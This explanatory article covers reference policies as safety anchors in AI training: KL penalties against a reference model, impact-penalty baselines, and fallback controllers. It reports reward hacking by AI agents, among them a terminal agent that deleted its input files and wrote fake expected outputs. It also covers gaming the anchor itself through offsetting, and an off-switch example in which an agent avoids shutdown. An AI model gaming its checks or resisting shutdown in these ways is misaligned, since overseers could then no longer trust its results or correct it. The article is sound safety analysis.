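# Reference policies as safety anchors: KL penalties, impact measures and fallback controllers

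## What a reference policy is and what it is meant to guarantee

In machine learning and control engineering, a reference policy is a way of behaving that designers already have some reason to trust and that they use to constrain a newly learned policy. It can be an earlier version of the same language model, a rule that amounts to doing nothing, or a simple controller that engineers verified years ago. Practitioners also call it an anchor. Some anchors penalize the learned policy for acting differently from the reference, some penalize it for leaving the world in a different state, and some take over from it when danger is near. All of them assume that the designers know more about the reference than about the policy they are training.

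### Policies, rewards and proxies

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, explains the basic terms using a household thermostat. The state is the room's current temperature, say 65°F, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is a number that scores the result, here 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, here turning the heater on below 70°F and off above it. A policy may also be random, assigning each action a probability, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. Reinforcement learning begins with a policy that turns the heater on and off more or less at random and adjusts it over many rounds of trial and error to get more reward. The goal is to maximize the total reward over time. A drone that hovers over a crowd of phone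 users gets more reward this minute than one that flies off to recharge, but it may soon run out of power and fail its mission, as Bista explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Suppose the installer has mounted the thermostat's sensor just above the heater. The designer wants a comfortable room, but the reward depends on the temperature at the sensor. Heating the whole room would push the sensor past 72 and lose reward, so the thermostat learns to heat in short bursts that hold the sensor at 70 and leave the far end of the room cold. The sensor-based score is a proxy reward, one that training optimises but that only approximates what the designer wants. Reward hacking is scoring high on the proxy while doing badly at the real aim. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gives a more extreme example, in which an office robot rewarded for an environment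 free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none.

Reward hacking is harder to define than to recognise. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that a reward equal to the true one with its sign flipped would also ruin a policy, yet that is arguably not hacking, because it was never a sensible proxy. They settle the matter by bringing in a reference, which they call the base policy. Take the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them (its occupancy measure), and compute both rewards there. If the two correlate positively, the proxy is a reasonable one. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

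J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where R is the true reward and J(π, R) is what policy π collects of it over time, with later rewards discounted.

### Why designers want a reference

This definition supports trusting a proxy only on familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human ones. The designer rewards average speed, a sensible choice because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among human drivers. Under optimisation, the autonomous cars learn to stop on a motorway on-ramp and block it. Traffic on the main road then flows freely and average speed rises, while the cars stuck on the ramp wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the designer would be unlikely to foresee the problem from data on human driving.

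The true reward in that simulator is the negative of total commute time. It fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380 under the policy that optimised speed alone, about 25 times worse. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the policy for departing from the base policy's action probabilities, it reached −1,330, better than the base policy. That result is slightly optimistic because it uses the best of several penalty strengths, chosen by the true reward, which a real designer could not measure. Policies without an anchor did worse than the base policy in all five settings the researchers tried, including an insulin controller and a chatbot. For the insulin controller, the policy trained with the same penalty did no better than the base policy.

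With language models, the proxy is often a trained model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations written by the original language model, then fitted a reward model, r, to their choices. Unless researchers collect fresh comparisons during training, the reward model learns only from the kind of text the original model writes. Ziegler and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the original model, partly to keep the policy from moving too far "from the range where r is valid". According to Lambert, over-optimised models produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches a badly wrong answer.

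Other designers use a reference because they cannot verify the new policy. Commercial aviation works with a threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, and a single aircraft would have to fly for some 114,000 years to log that many hours. Formal proof is also difficult, because neural-network controllers are often too complex and changeable for rigorous guarantees. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, start from the premise that such components are untrustworthy by definition. Engineers can instead verify a simple controller that can always rescue the system, along with the handover to it. That proof gets no harder when the learned policy grows or changes. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the learned policy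 as well, and present the rescue as an addition to it.

### Three anchors on one robot

A hypothetical robot delivers medicines along hospital corridors. Its learned policy chooses speed and direction, and its proxy reward is the number of deliveries per hour. An older, slower policy has done the job for a year without hurting anyone.

The hospital can train the new policy to stay near the old one. At a blind corner the old policy slows down with probability 0.9 and keeps its speed with probability 0.1; the new one does each half the time. The usual measure of the gap is the KL divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, taken over what the new policy does. Here it comes to 0.51 nats, the nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. If each nat costs 2 units of reward, the new habit costs 1.02 units at every such corner, and it beats the old habit only if it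 brings in more than that. Writing λ for the price, the training objective is:

maximise proxy reward − λ × distance (learned policy's action probabilities, reference policy's action probabilities)

When the distance is KL divergence, this penalty is called a KL penalty. Lambert finds it in most systems that learn from human feedback as of 2026, although several recent training recipes leave it out.

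An impact penalty concerns the state of the ward and not the robot's choice of actions. The designer compares the world as it is with a baseline state, the one that some harmless policy would have produced. The simplest candidate is the inaction policy, under which the robot stands still:

maximise proxy reward − λ × distance (actual state of the world, baseline state)

This spares the designer from having to list everything the robot must not damage, which would be impossible. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then need others for electrical sockets, walls and everything else in the room. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) defend the penalty as a coarse approximation, because people have already arranged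 most of their surroundings to suit themselves and a robot should mostly leave them as they are. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain how the penalty can discourage damage while still letting the robot work. Walking through a vase saves only a few steps, and the penalty outweighs that gain. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking them. In the same way, the hospital robot should steer round a drip stand but still open the pharmacy door.

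The two distances, one in action probabilities and the other in effects on the environment, can differ widely for the same behaviour. If a hospital robot switches from the left side of the corridor to the right, its action probabilities change a great deal, but the hospital is hardly affected. If it starts to leave a fire door propped open on one trip in a thousand, the effect on the hospital is large even though the robot's action probabilities have barely changed.

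In both objectives, λ (β in many papers) sets how much proxy reward it takes to offset each unit of distance from the reference policy. If λ is zero, the reference policy has no effect. If λ is very high, the robot copies its predecessor or, when the baseline is the inaction policy, stays on its charging dock. At any value in between, a large enough gain in proxy reward outweighs the penalty for any departure whose distance is finite.

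A fallback controller involves no such price. It is a simpler, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one may lead to danger, and the rule is a switch:

- if the fallback controller could still keep the system safe after the learned policy's next action, carry out that action;
- otherwise, carry out the fallback controller's action.

Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, a 2025 paper on steering vehicles along a path, divides it into a high-performance controller, a high-assurance controller and a decision module, which chooses between the two controllers at run time and hands control back once the system is safe and stable. The fallback controller on the hospital robot might only brake, which is enough because the two controllers need not offer the same functions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical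 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this point as fundamental to the design. Nesti and colleagues built a similar robot, a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, whose monitor can limit its speed and its distance from obstacles.

The decision module has to switch to the fallback controller before the system leaves the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can save. In their best example of a timely switch, the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system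 levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A verified mechanism of this kind keeps the system safe whatever the learned policy does, as long as the real system behaves like the engineers' model. Suppose the hospital robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second. It stops in 0.75 metres, so a decision module that switches to braking one metre from an obstacle leaves enough room. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop, so the guarantee no longer holds even though the proof is correct.

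| Anchor | Comparison | When it acts | Promise | What must be true of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Action probabilities of the learned policy and of an earlier one | Training | A soft trade-off against proxy reward | It behaves acceptably, and the proxy reward is reliable on the behaviour it produces |
| Impact penalty | The actual state of the world and a baseline state | Planning, or training on the penalised reward | A soft trade-off against proxy reward | The baseline policy is harmless in this setting |
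| Fallback controller | The system's state, or its predicted next state, and the recoverable region | Run time | A guarantee, conditional on a model of the system | It keeps the system safe from every state in the recoverable region |

A KL penalty applies only during training, so afterwards nothing compares the robot with its predecessor unless somebody builds a separate monitor. A team can combine all three anchors. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller, so engineers can use a second neural network as the fallback.

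### Three questions to ask of any anchor

A reference policy may itself be unsafe. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a policy hacks its reward only if it does worse than the base policy, so if the hospital's old robot clipped someone's heels once a week, a new one that does the same isn't reward hacking. Doing nothing can be dangerous too. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, and Lindner and colleagues mention a car on a highway. A reference can also be harmless but bad at the job. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a strict penalty then limits the learned policy to the reference's level of performance, while a looser one gives it room to exploit the proxy reward.

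A reference policy can become outdated. The old robot's habits suited last year's corridors, but a builder may since have put a door where it used to speed up. In language-model training, the policy being trained changes, and some researchers periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of it, which is called a reference reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports significantly higher true reward with resets than from a single stage of training, which surprised its authors. Keeping the original reference is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice.

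An optimiser can exploit the anchor, because the anchor is part of the score that training maximises. In a simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back and lets it break, because the vase is broken in the baseline state and the agent is penalised for any deviation from that state. Similarly, the hospital robot may never learn to brake if it trains with the fallback controller switched on and receives no penalty when the controller rescues it.

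## Holding a language model close to a reference model with a KL penalty

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Engineers can therefore calculate the KL penalty by running two models on the same text and comparing how likely each was to produce it.

### The procedure

The reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. Developers make this model by training a pretrained model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Reinforcement learning normally starts from the same model, so the policy and the frozen reference are identical at first and the penalty is zero.

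Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, gives code for the comparison. With the update added, one round of training goes like this:

1. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x.
2. Both models score that response, each giving a log-probability for every token the policy wrote.
3. The trainer adds up each model's log-probabilities and subtracts the reference's total from the policy's. The difference is the log-ratio, ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x).
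4. The trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward and updates the policy on what is left.

Averaged over many of the policy's own responses, the log-ratio equals the KL divergence, so the objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward model scores the response as a whole, whereas the log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If the policy gave a token probability 0.5 and the reference gave it 0.25, that token adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the policy gave another token 0.2 and the reference gave it 0.4, that token subtracts the same amount. A single response can therefore have a negative log-ratio, although the expected value under the policy, which is the KL divergence, is never negative.

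### The best policy under the penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy for a given prompt is to produce the highest-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from reward hacking because it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. In practice, it makes text repetitive and less fluent, as researchers have seen in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

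The penalty changes the optimum, and the new one has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

where the sum runs over all responses y. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

The expression in the inner brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum and divide by it:

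π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, B's weight grows by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, to 0.74, while A's stays at 0.9. After renormalising, B has a probability of 45%. The policy is then 0.41 nats from the reference, so the penalty is 0.20 and the average reward is 0.45, for a net score of 0.25. Always answering B would raise the reward to 1, but the divergence would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The penalty would then be 1.15 and the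 net score −0.15, which is lower than the unchanged reference's score of 0.1.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior over good text, before any rewards are taken into account. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. On this view the penalty is part of the definition of the target, and the training algorithm is only one way to reach it. Another is to leave the original model unchanged and filter or reweight its output. If the requirement is an absolute ban, say on swearing, the target is the reference with every offending text removed, whatever its reward, and the remaining probabilities renormalised.

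They also point to a related method that minimises a slightly different divergence and gets comparable results, though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that the usual recipe works because of the divergence rather than reward maximisation. But they concede that their account gives little help in choosing β. It also does not explain why reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues in 2022.

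### How a faulty response escapes

A Bayesian update is unreliable if its evidence is unreliable, and a proxy reward can be badly wrong about text the reference almost never produces. Suppose the example also includes a nonsense response, C. The reference produces it once in a million times, but a flaw in the reward model gives it a score of 10.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Optimum without C, β = 0.5 | Optimum with C, β = 0.5 | Optimum with C, β = 1 |
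|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 54.9% | 0.2% | 75.4% |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 45.1% | 0.2% | 22.8% |
| C | 0.000001 | 10 | – | 99.7% | 1.8% |

At β = 0.5, the reward multiplies C's weight by exp(20), about 485 million, so C gets almost all the probability. The policy ends up 13.7 nats from the reference, which gives a penalty of 6.9, well below C's reward of 10. Doubling β keeps C's share under 2%, but it also halves the share of the good response B.

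The table suggests a rough rule. Before C arrives, the other responses have a total weight close to 1. C's weight is p exp(r/β), where p is its reference probability, so C starts to dominate when that product passes 1:

r > β ln(1/p)

Here the threshold is 0.5 × 13.8, or 6.9. (The other responses have a total weight of 1.64, so C reaches half the probability at a reward of 7.15.) The penalty is weak against large errors because the threshold depends on the logarithm of p, so making C a thousand times rarer raises the threshold by only 3.5. In real text every long response is extremely improbable, so p should stand for the total probability of all responses that share the flaw.

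The formula describes a fully optimised policy, which training may never reach. A run that samples 100,000 responses from the reference has about a one-in-ten chance of producing C, and training cannot reinforce a response that is never sampled. This protection weakens if training on some other reward shifts the policy towards text where C is more likely.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same reference model but no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy π* gives the reward as r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. The standard model of human preferences depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so the β ln Z term cancels. The trainer can then fit the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses by raising the preferred response's log-ratio relative to the rejected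 one's. The reference is normally a frozen model, as before, and β still sets how far training on preferences can move the policy away from it.

### Direction, estimators and controllers

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty uses reverse KL, which averages over what the policy writes, so it penalises new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour lightly. Suppose the reference model adds a safety warning to a response one time in ten. A policy that never adds the warning but is otherwise unchanged is only ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, from the reference, and at β = 0.5 the penalty is about 0.05 units of reward. Measured the other way, as KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence would be infinite. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning works in that other direction, because its samples come from the training data and the model has to cover all of them. If a reference model is valuable for rare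 habits such as refusals or warnings, the usual penalty protects them poorly, and other distance measures may work better.

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers estimate the divergence from samples. John Schulman described three common estimators in 2020. All three use the ratio ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y), where y is a response sampled from the policy. The table gives their values for the policy that answers B 45% of the time. That policy's true divergence from the reference is 0.41 nats.

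| Estimator | Formula | After a sample of A | After a sample of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln ρ | −0.49 | 1.51 | 0.41 |
| k2 | ½ (ln ρ)² | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| k3 | ρ − 1 − ln ρ | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

k1 is the plain log-ratio. It is right on average but noisy. k2 is steadier but biased, here by about 40%. k3 is right on average and never negative, which makes it a popular choice.

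An estimator that gives the right value can still give the wrong gradient. Putting k1 directly into the loss and differentiating it on samples from the current policy gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty does nothing. Doing the same with k3 gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of the intended KL(π ‖ π_ref). Subtracting k1 from the reward, as in the procedure above, avoids both errors. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training with stale samples, follows earlier advice to do this.

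As for β, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) did not always fix it in advance. They could choose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 e)

If the policy has drifted too far, β rises and pulls it back. This is slow because the limit lets β grow by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates, however large the overshoot. Lambert points out that runs with different random seeds end at the same divergence, which makes experiments comparable. But the divergence can still exceed the target, and the controller doesn't check whether that divergence produces good responses. Most developers who still use a penalty have gone back to a small constant β, such as the 0.05 used in the open-source training library open-instruct. Developers can also lower β in steps during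 training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this worked better than a constant β but not better than reference resets.

### Early evidence against reward hacking

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested the KL penalty in a simulation at OpenAI. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, and measured the gold score as they optimised policies against the proxies. At any given KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the initial model, much like stopping training earlier, and widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warned that the finding might be sensitive to the training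 settings.

This need not conflict with the gains that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in their traffic simulator. They compared penalised policies with one trained without any anchor, and an unpenalised run stopped at the right moment might have done as well. The penalty lets a team set the stopping point beforehand, but the team still has to choose the right one.

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), which trained models on arithmetic puzzles, found no penalty strength that worked well with a reward model. A strong penalty held back learning, and a weak one let performance drop. Without any penalty, performance improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the model found responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Performance kept improving when the same algorithm received the true score instead. The paper proposed a stricter anchor that limits the policy to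 the tokens the reference model assigns the highest probability. This rule would exclude response C if any of its tokens fell outside the permitted set.

### Practice in 2026

Much of today's training uses a true or nearly true score, which a program produces by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on the model's code. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty, and it is disappearing from recipes for tool-using agents. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, says that its developers removed the term from reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". (The β = 2 in its equations is a bound unrelated to the KL penalty.) Lambert also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty or reference policy.

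Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained TMAX, a family of small models that work in a computer terminal. They report in *TMAX* that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, and they set β to 0. They give no figures for the comparison, so their finding supports the direction of the trade-off but not its size.

All of these developers publish their models' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic described KL penalties in their 2022 papers on learning from human feedback, but papers that old are poor evidence of how either company trains its models now. Anyone judging a safety claim about a closed model needs the developer's current account of its training, including which model served as the reference, what β was and how far the final policy moved from the reference.

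Lambert argues that the penalty matters less now because checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. That seems right for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, but for agent tasks it depends on the checker. When Ivison and colleagues had another language model review their 14,601 training tasks, it judged that 76% had automatic checks so weak that a model could pass without fully completing the task. They have since repaired most of these. In a light check of benchmark runs by their trained 9-billion-parameter model, they also found two clear cases of reward hacking, both of which scored zero. In one, the agent had deleted the documents it was supposed to process, so it created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. The model had trained without a penalty, but there was no penalised run for comparison, so these cases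 don't show that a penalty would have helped.

### Training collapse and trust regions

These teams worry more about collapse, in which the reward crashes during training, than about reward hacking. Large systems generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. Samples also become outdated as the policy changes. In the TMAX runs, instability grew after ten turns of tool use and was absent from pilot runs with fewer than five.

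Experiments have given mixed results on whether a KL penalty helps with this. *Ring-Zero* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that it does. It applied reinforcement learning to pretrained models of up to a trillion parameters, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Training of a 104-billion-parameter model stayed stable with the penalty, but without it the gap between the two programs' probabilities kept growing and the reward crashed. The first stage used β = 0.0001, the k3 estimator and a reference replaced every 400 steps. A later stage dropped the penalty after changing how the loss weighted long responses, and training remained stable.

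In *Stable Asynchrony*, a KL coefficient of β = 0.001 did not prevent a 1.5-billion-parameter model from collapsing when its samples were very stale, and it lowered the best accuracy the model reached. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) found the same coefficient ineffective even with fresh samples, with the reward falling to zero around step 900. The paper attributes this to the penalty limiting the average distance from the reference but not the few harmful individual updates. A stronger penalty did stabilise a related method in the same paper.

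Coefficients this small can hardly act as anchors in the sense of the A/B/C example. If a correct answer earns 1 and β is 0.001, the threshold rule gives ln(1/p) = 1,000. The policy can therefore shift to any kind of response that earns the full reward, despite the penalty, unless the reference probability of that kind is below exp(−1000). The most likely benefit of keeping a penalty this small is numerical stability, and a safety case should not count it as a limit on behaviour.

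Many recipes rely instead on a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move from the version of itself that generated the current batch of samples. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, enforces one by removing the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set ratio. TMAX uses a variant that masks tokens when their training and sampling probabilities differ too much. GLM-5 combines a PPO-style limit with a mask that drops any token whose training and sampling probabilities differ by more than a factor of two.

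A trust region moves with the policy. Suppose each update raises the log-odds of response C by 0.1. Each update then moves the policy by at most about 0.00125 nats, but after 185 updates the probability of C has risen from one in a million to 99%. A trust region keeps each step safe for the optimiser but doesn't limit the total distance. An anchor to a fixed reference limits that distance, or at least penalises it.

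Staying close to a reference model is easy to confuse with staying close to the policy that generated the samples, because a KL penalty can enforce either. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, trains its comparison method with a KL penalty of β = 0.04, but measures it against the sampling policy, since those models start from scratch and have no reference. Without the penalty, training collapsed when the reward came only at the end. Ring-Zero falls between the two because it refreshes its reference. Readers can therefore infer little about safety from a team's use of a KL penalty unless they know which model it is measured against.

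GLM-5's final training stage uses finished models from earlier stages as reference models, or teachers, to recover skills that later training had eroded. For each token the policy generates, the training signal is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's. The average of this signal is minus the KL divergence from the teacher, so this stage trains the policy only to match the teacher, with no separate reward.

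### Staying close without a penalty

A policy trained without a KL penalty can still stay close to its starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved much more of what the model could already do. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. Lambert quotes an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, so even teams that do not penalise the divergence can use it as an easy-to-measure warning sign of forgetting.

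Their explanation is that reinforcement learning samples from the model itself. It can strengthen only responses that the model already gives sometimes, so among the policies that solve the task, it tends to find one close to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to match the data, even when they differ greatly from what the model would produce.

This tendency favours the nearest policy that earns a high reward, but it places no limit on unsafe behaviour. If only the faulty response C earns a high reward, the nearest such policy still produces C. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the forgetting of prior knowledge and capabilities, which is different from losing a habit of refusing dangerous requests.

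### How much safety closeness provides

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a thought experiment to argue for keeping a model close to its reference. A wish-granting machine, asked to get your mother out of a burning building, blows up the building, which throws her out at great speed. The post suggests that modern training makes such solutions less likely because it shifts probability between actions in small steps, so a model would not choose the explosion unless similar strategies had worked for it before. The post acknowledges that such solutions remain possible, and that designers would rather limit changes in outcomes than changes in action probabilities.

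Most of the methods the post lists, including PPO, keep the policy close to its previous version rather than to a known good base. This protects much less well, as the 185 updates show. The argument does apply to a penalty against a fixed reference, if β is large enough to matter.

A reply to the post doubts even that, arguing that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence. On this view, the penalty keeps the model from producing gibberish but does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could still hack its reward in "long beautiful paragraphs".

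The arithmetic mostly supports the reply. If the policy picks up a slightly different style that adds 0.02 nats per token to the KL divergence, the total over a 500-token response is 10 nats. If the style stays the same but at one point the policy always fakes a test result, which the reference would do one time in a hundred, that choice adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The penalty for the harmless change is more than twice the penalty for the harmful one, much as the hospital robot would be penalised more for switching to the other side of the corridor than for propping open the fire door.

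Closeness does give a real guarantee when the divergence is small. If the reference does something with probability p, and the policy is at most K nats away, then the policy's own probability q of doing it must satisfy

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

For a one-in-a-million behaviour and the 0.41 nats of the first example, q can be at most about 4%. That prevents the behaviour from dominating the policy's output, but still allows it to become about 40,000 times more common. At 14 nats, the policy could do it every time. An average over prompts can also hide where the policy changed. A policy could average 0.41 nats by always misbehaving on one prompt in 34 and matching the reference exactly on the rest.

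## Choosing the baseline for an impact penalty

The designer of an impact penalty has to decide which state of the world counts as no impact. Krakovna and colleagues separate this choice of baseline state from the choice of deviation measure d, which quantifies how far the actual state is from the baseline. The penalty subtracts λ × d from the agent's reward at every step.

A bad baseline can give the agent a reason to interfere with events it did not cause, or to undo its own work. The agent can also end up indifferent between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred if the penalty uses a bad measure of deviation from the baseline.

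### Three baselines and their incentives

Suppose the hospital robot leaves its dock at 10:00 and pushes a chair aside at 10:05.

- The starting-state baseline is the hospital as it was at 10:00.
- The inaction baseline is the hospital as it would be at 10:05 if the robot had stayed on its dock all along.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the hospital as it would be if the robot had done everything it really did until a moment ago, and had then stood still instead of pushing the chair.

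Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*. They point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things well, and the inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way at the start will do so. The stepwise baseline assumes that people keep rearranging things in response to the agent.

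The starting-state baseline is the easiest to compute, but it penalizes the agent for changes that others make. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld, a simulated world of a few squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can bring back the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to knock the dish off the belt first, which is called interference. The inaction baseline removes this incentive because the person eats the sushi in that baseline too.

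The inaction baseline has its own problem, offsetting, in which the agent undoes the result of its task. The standard example is the agent mentioned earlier, which rescues a vase from a belt and then puts it back. Suppose that, once the vase has broken in the baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 2 points for each step the real vase is intact, and that 15 such steps remain. The agent loses 30 points if it leaves the vase on the floor. It loses far fewer if it puts the vase back, and it has already collected its reward for the rescue.

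Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for moving the vase only once, at the step where it earns the reward. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The starting-state baseline also passes this test, but only because the vase was intact at the start. Under that baseline, a robot that earned a single reward for painting a door would still have a reason to strip the paint off afterwards.

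### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

In its simple form, the stepwise baseline misses damage that takes time. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later:

1. Straight after the action, the vase is intact on the belt, and in the baseline it is intact on the floor. The penalty is small or zero.
2. At the next step, the baseline branches off from a state in which the vase is already on the belt. If the agent stands still, the actual and baseline states are identical.
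3. At the step after that, the vase breaks in both, and the penalty is zero again.

The agent has broken a vase almost for free. To prevent this, designers use inaction rollouts, which are predictions of what will happen if the agent does nothing from a given state onwards:

1. Take the actual state after the action, and the baseline state.
2. Use a model of the environment to apply the inaction policy to both, step after step.
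3. At each step k, work out the value V of both predicted states.
4. Average each series with the weights (1 − γ)γ^k, which add up to 1, and charge the agent for the difference between the averages.

Let V be 1 while the agent can still save the vase and 0 once it has broken. In the rollout from the belt, V is 1 now and at the next step, then 0 after that, so the average is (1 − γ)(1 + γ), or 1 − γ². In the rollout from the baseline, the average is 1. The difference is γ², or 0.98 if γ is 0.99. The agent now receives nearly the full penalty for a broken vase as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

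This recursive version comes from Krakovna and colleagues. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later point, up to nine steps ahead, which is simpler but misses whatever happens after that. They also give an example of how much omitting the rollout can change the penalty. An agent will be shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. The penalty for disabling the switch is only 1 unit when the baseline is one step of inaction, because the agent could still disable it a step later. It rises to 1/(1 − γ), or 250 units at their discount factor of 0.996, when the baseline is the shutdown that continued inaction leads to.

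### Measuring the distance from the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues build their measures on reachability. If the best policy needs N steps to get from state x to state y, then

reach(x, y) = E[γ^N]

and the value is 0 if the agent can never get there. Unreachability is the simplest measure:

d_UR = 1 − reach(actual, baseline)

With γ = 0.99, a baseline state five steps away gives a distance of 0.049. With γ = 1, only irreversible changes count. In both cases, every irreversible change gives the maximum distance of 1, whether trivial or catastrophic.

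Relative reachability instead asks how many states the agent has put out of reach. It averages the loss over all n states y:

d_RR = (1/n) Σ max( reach(baseline, y) − reach(actual, y), 0 )

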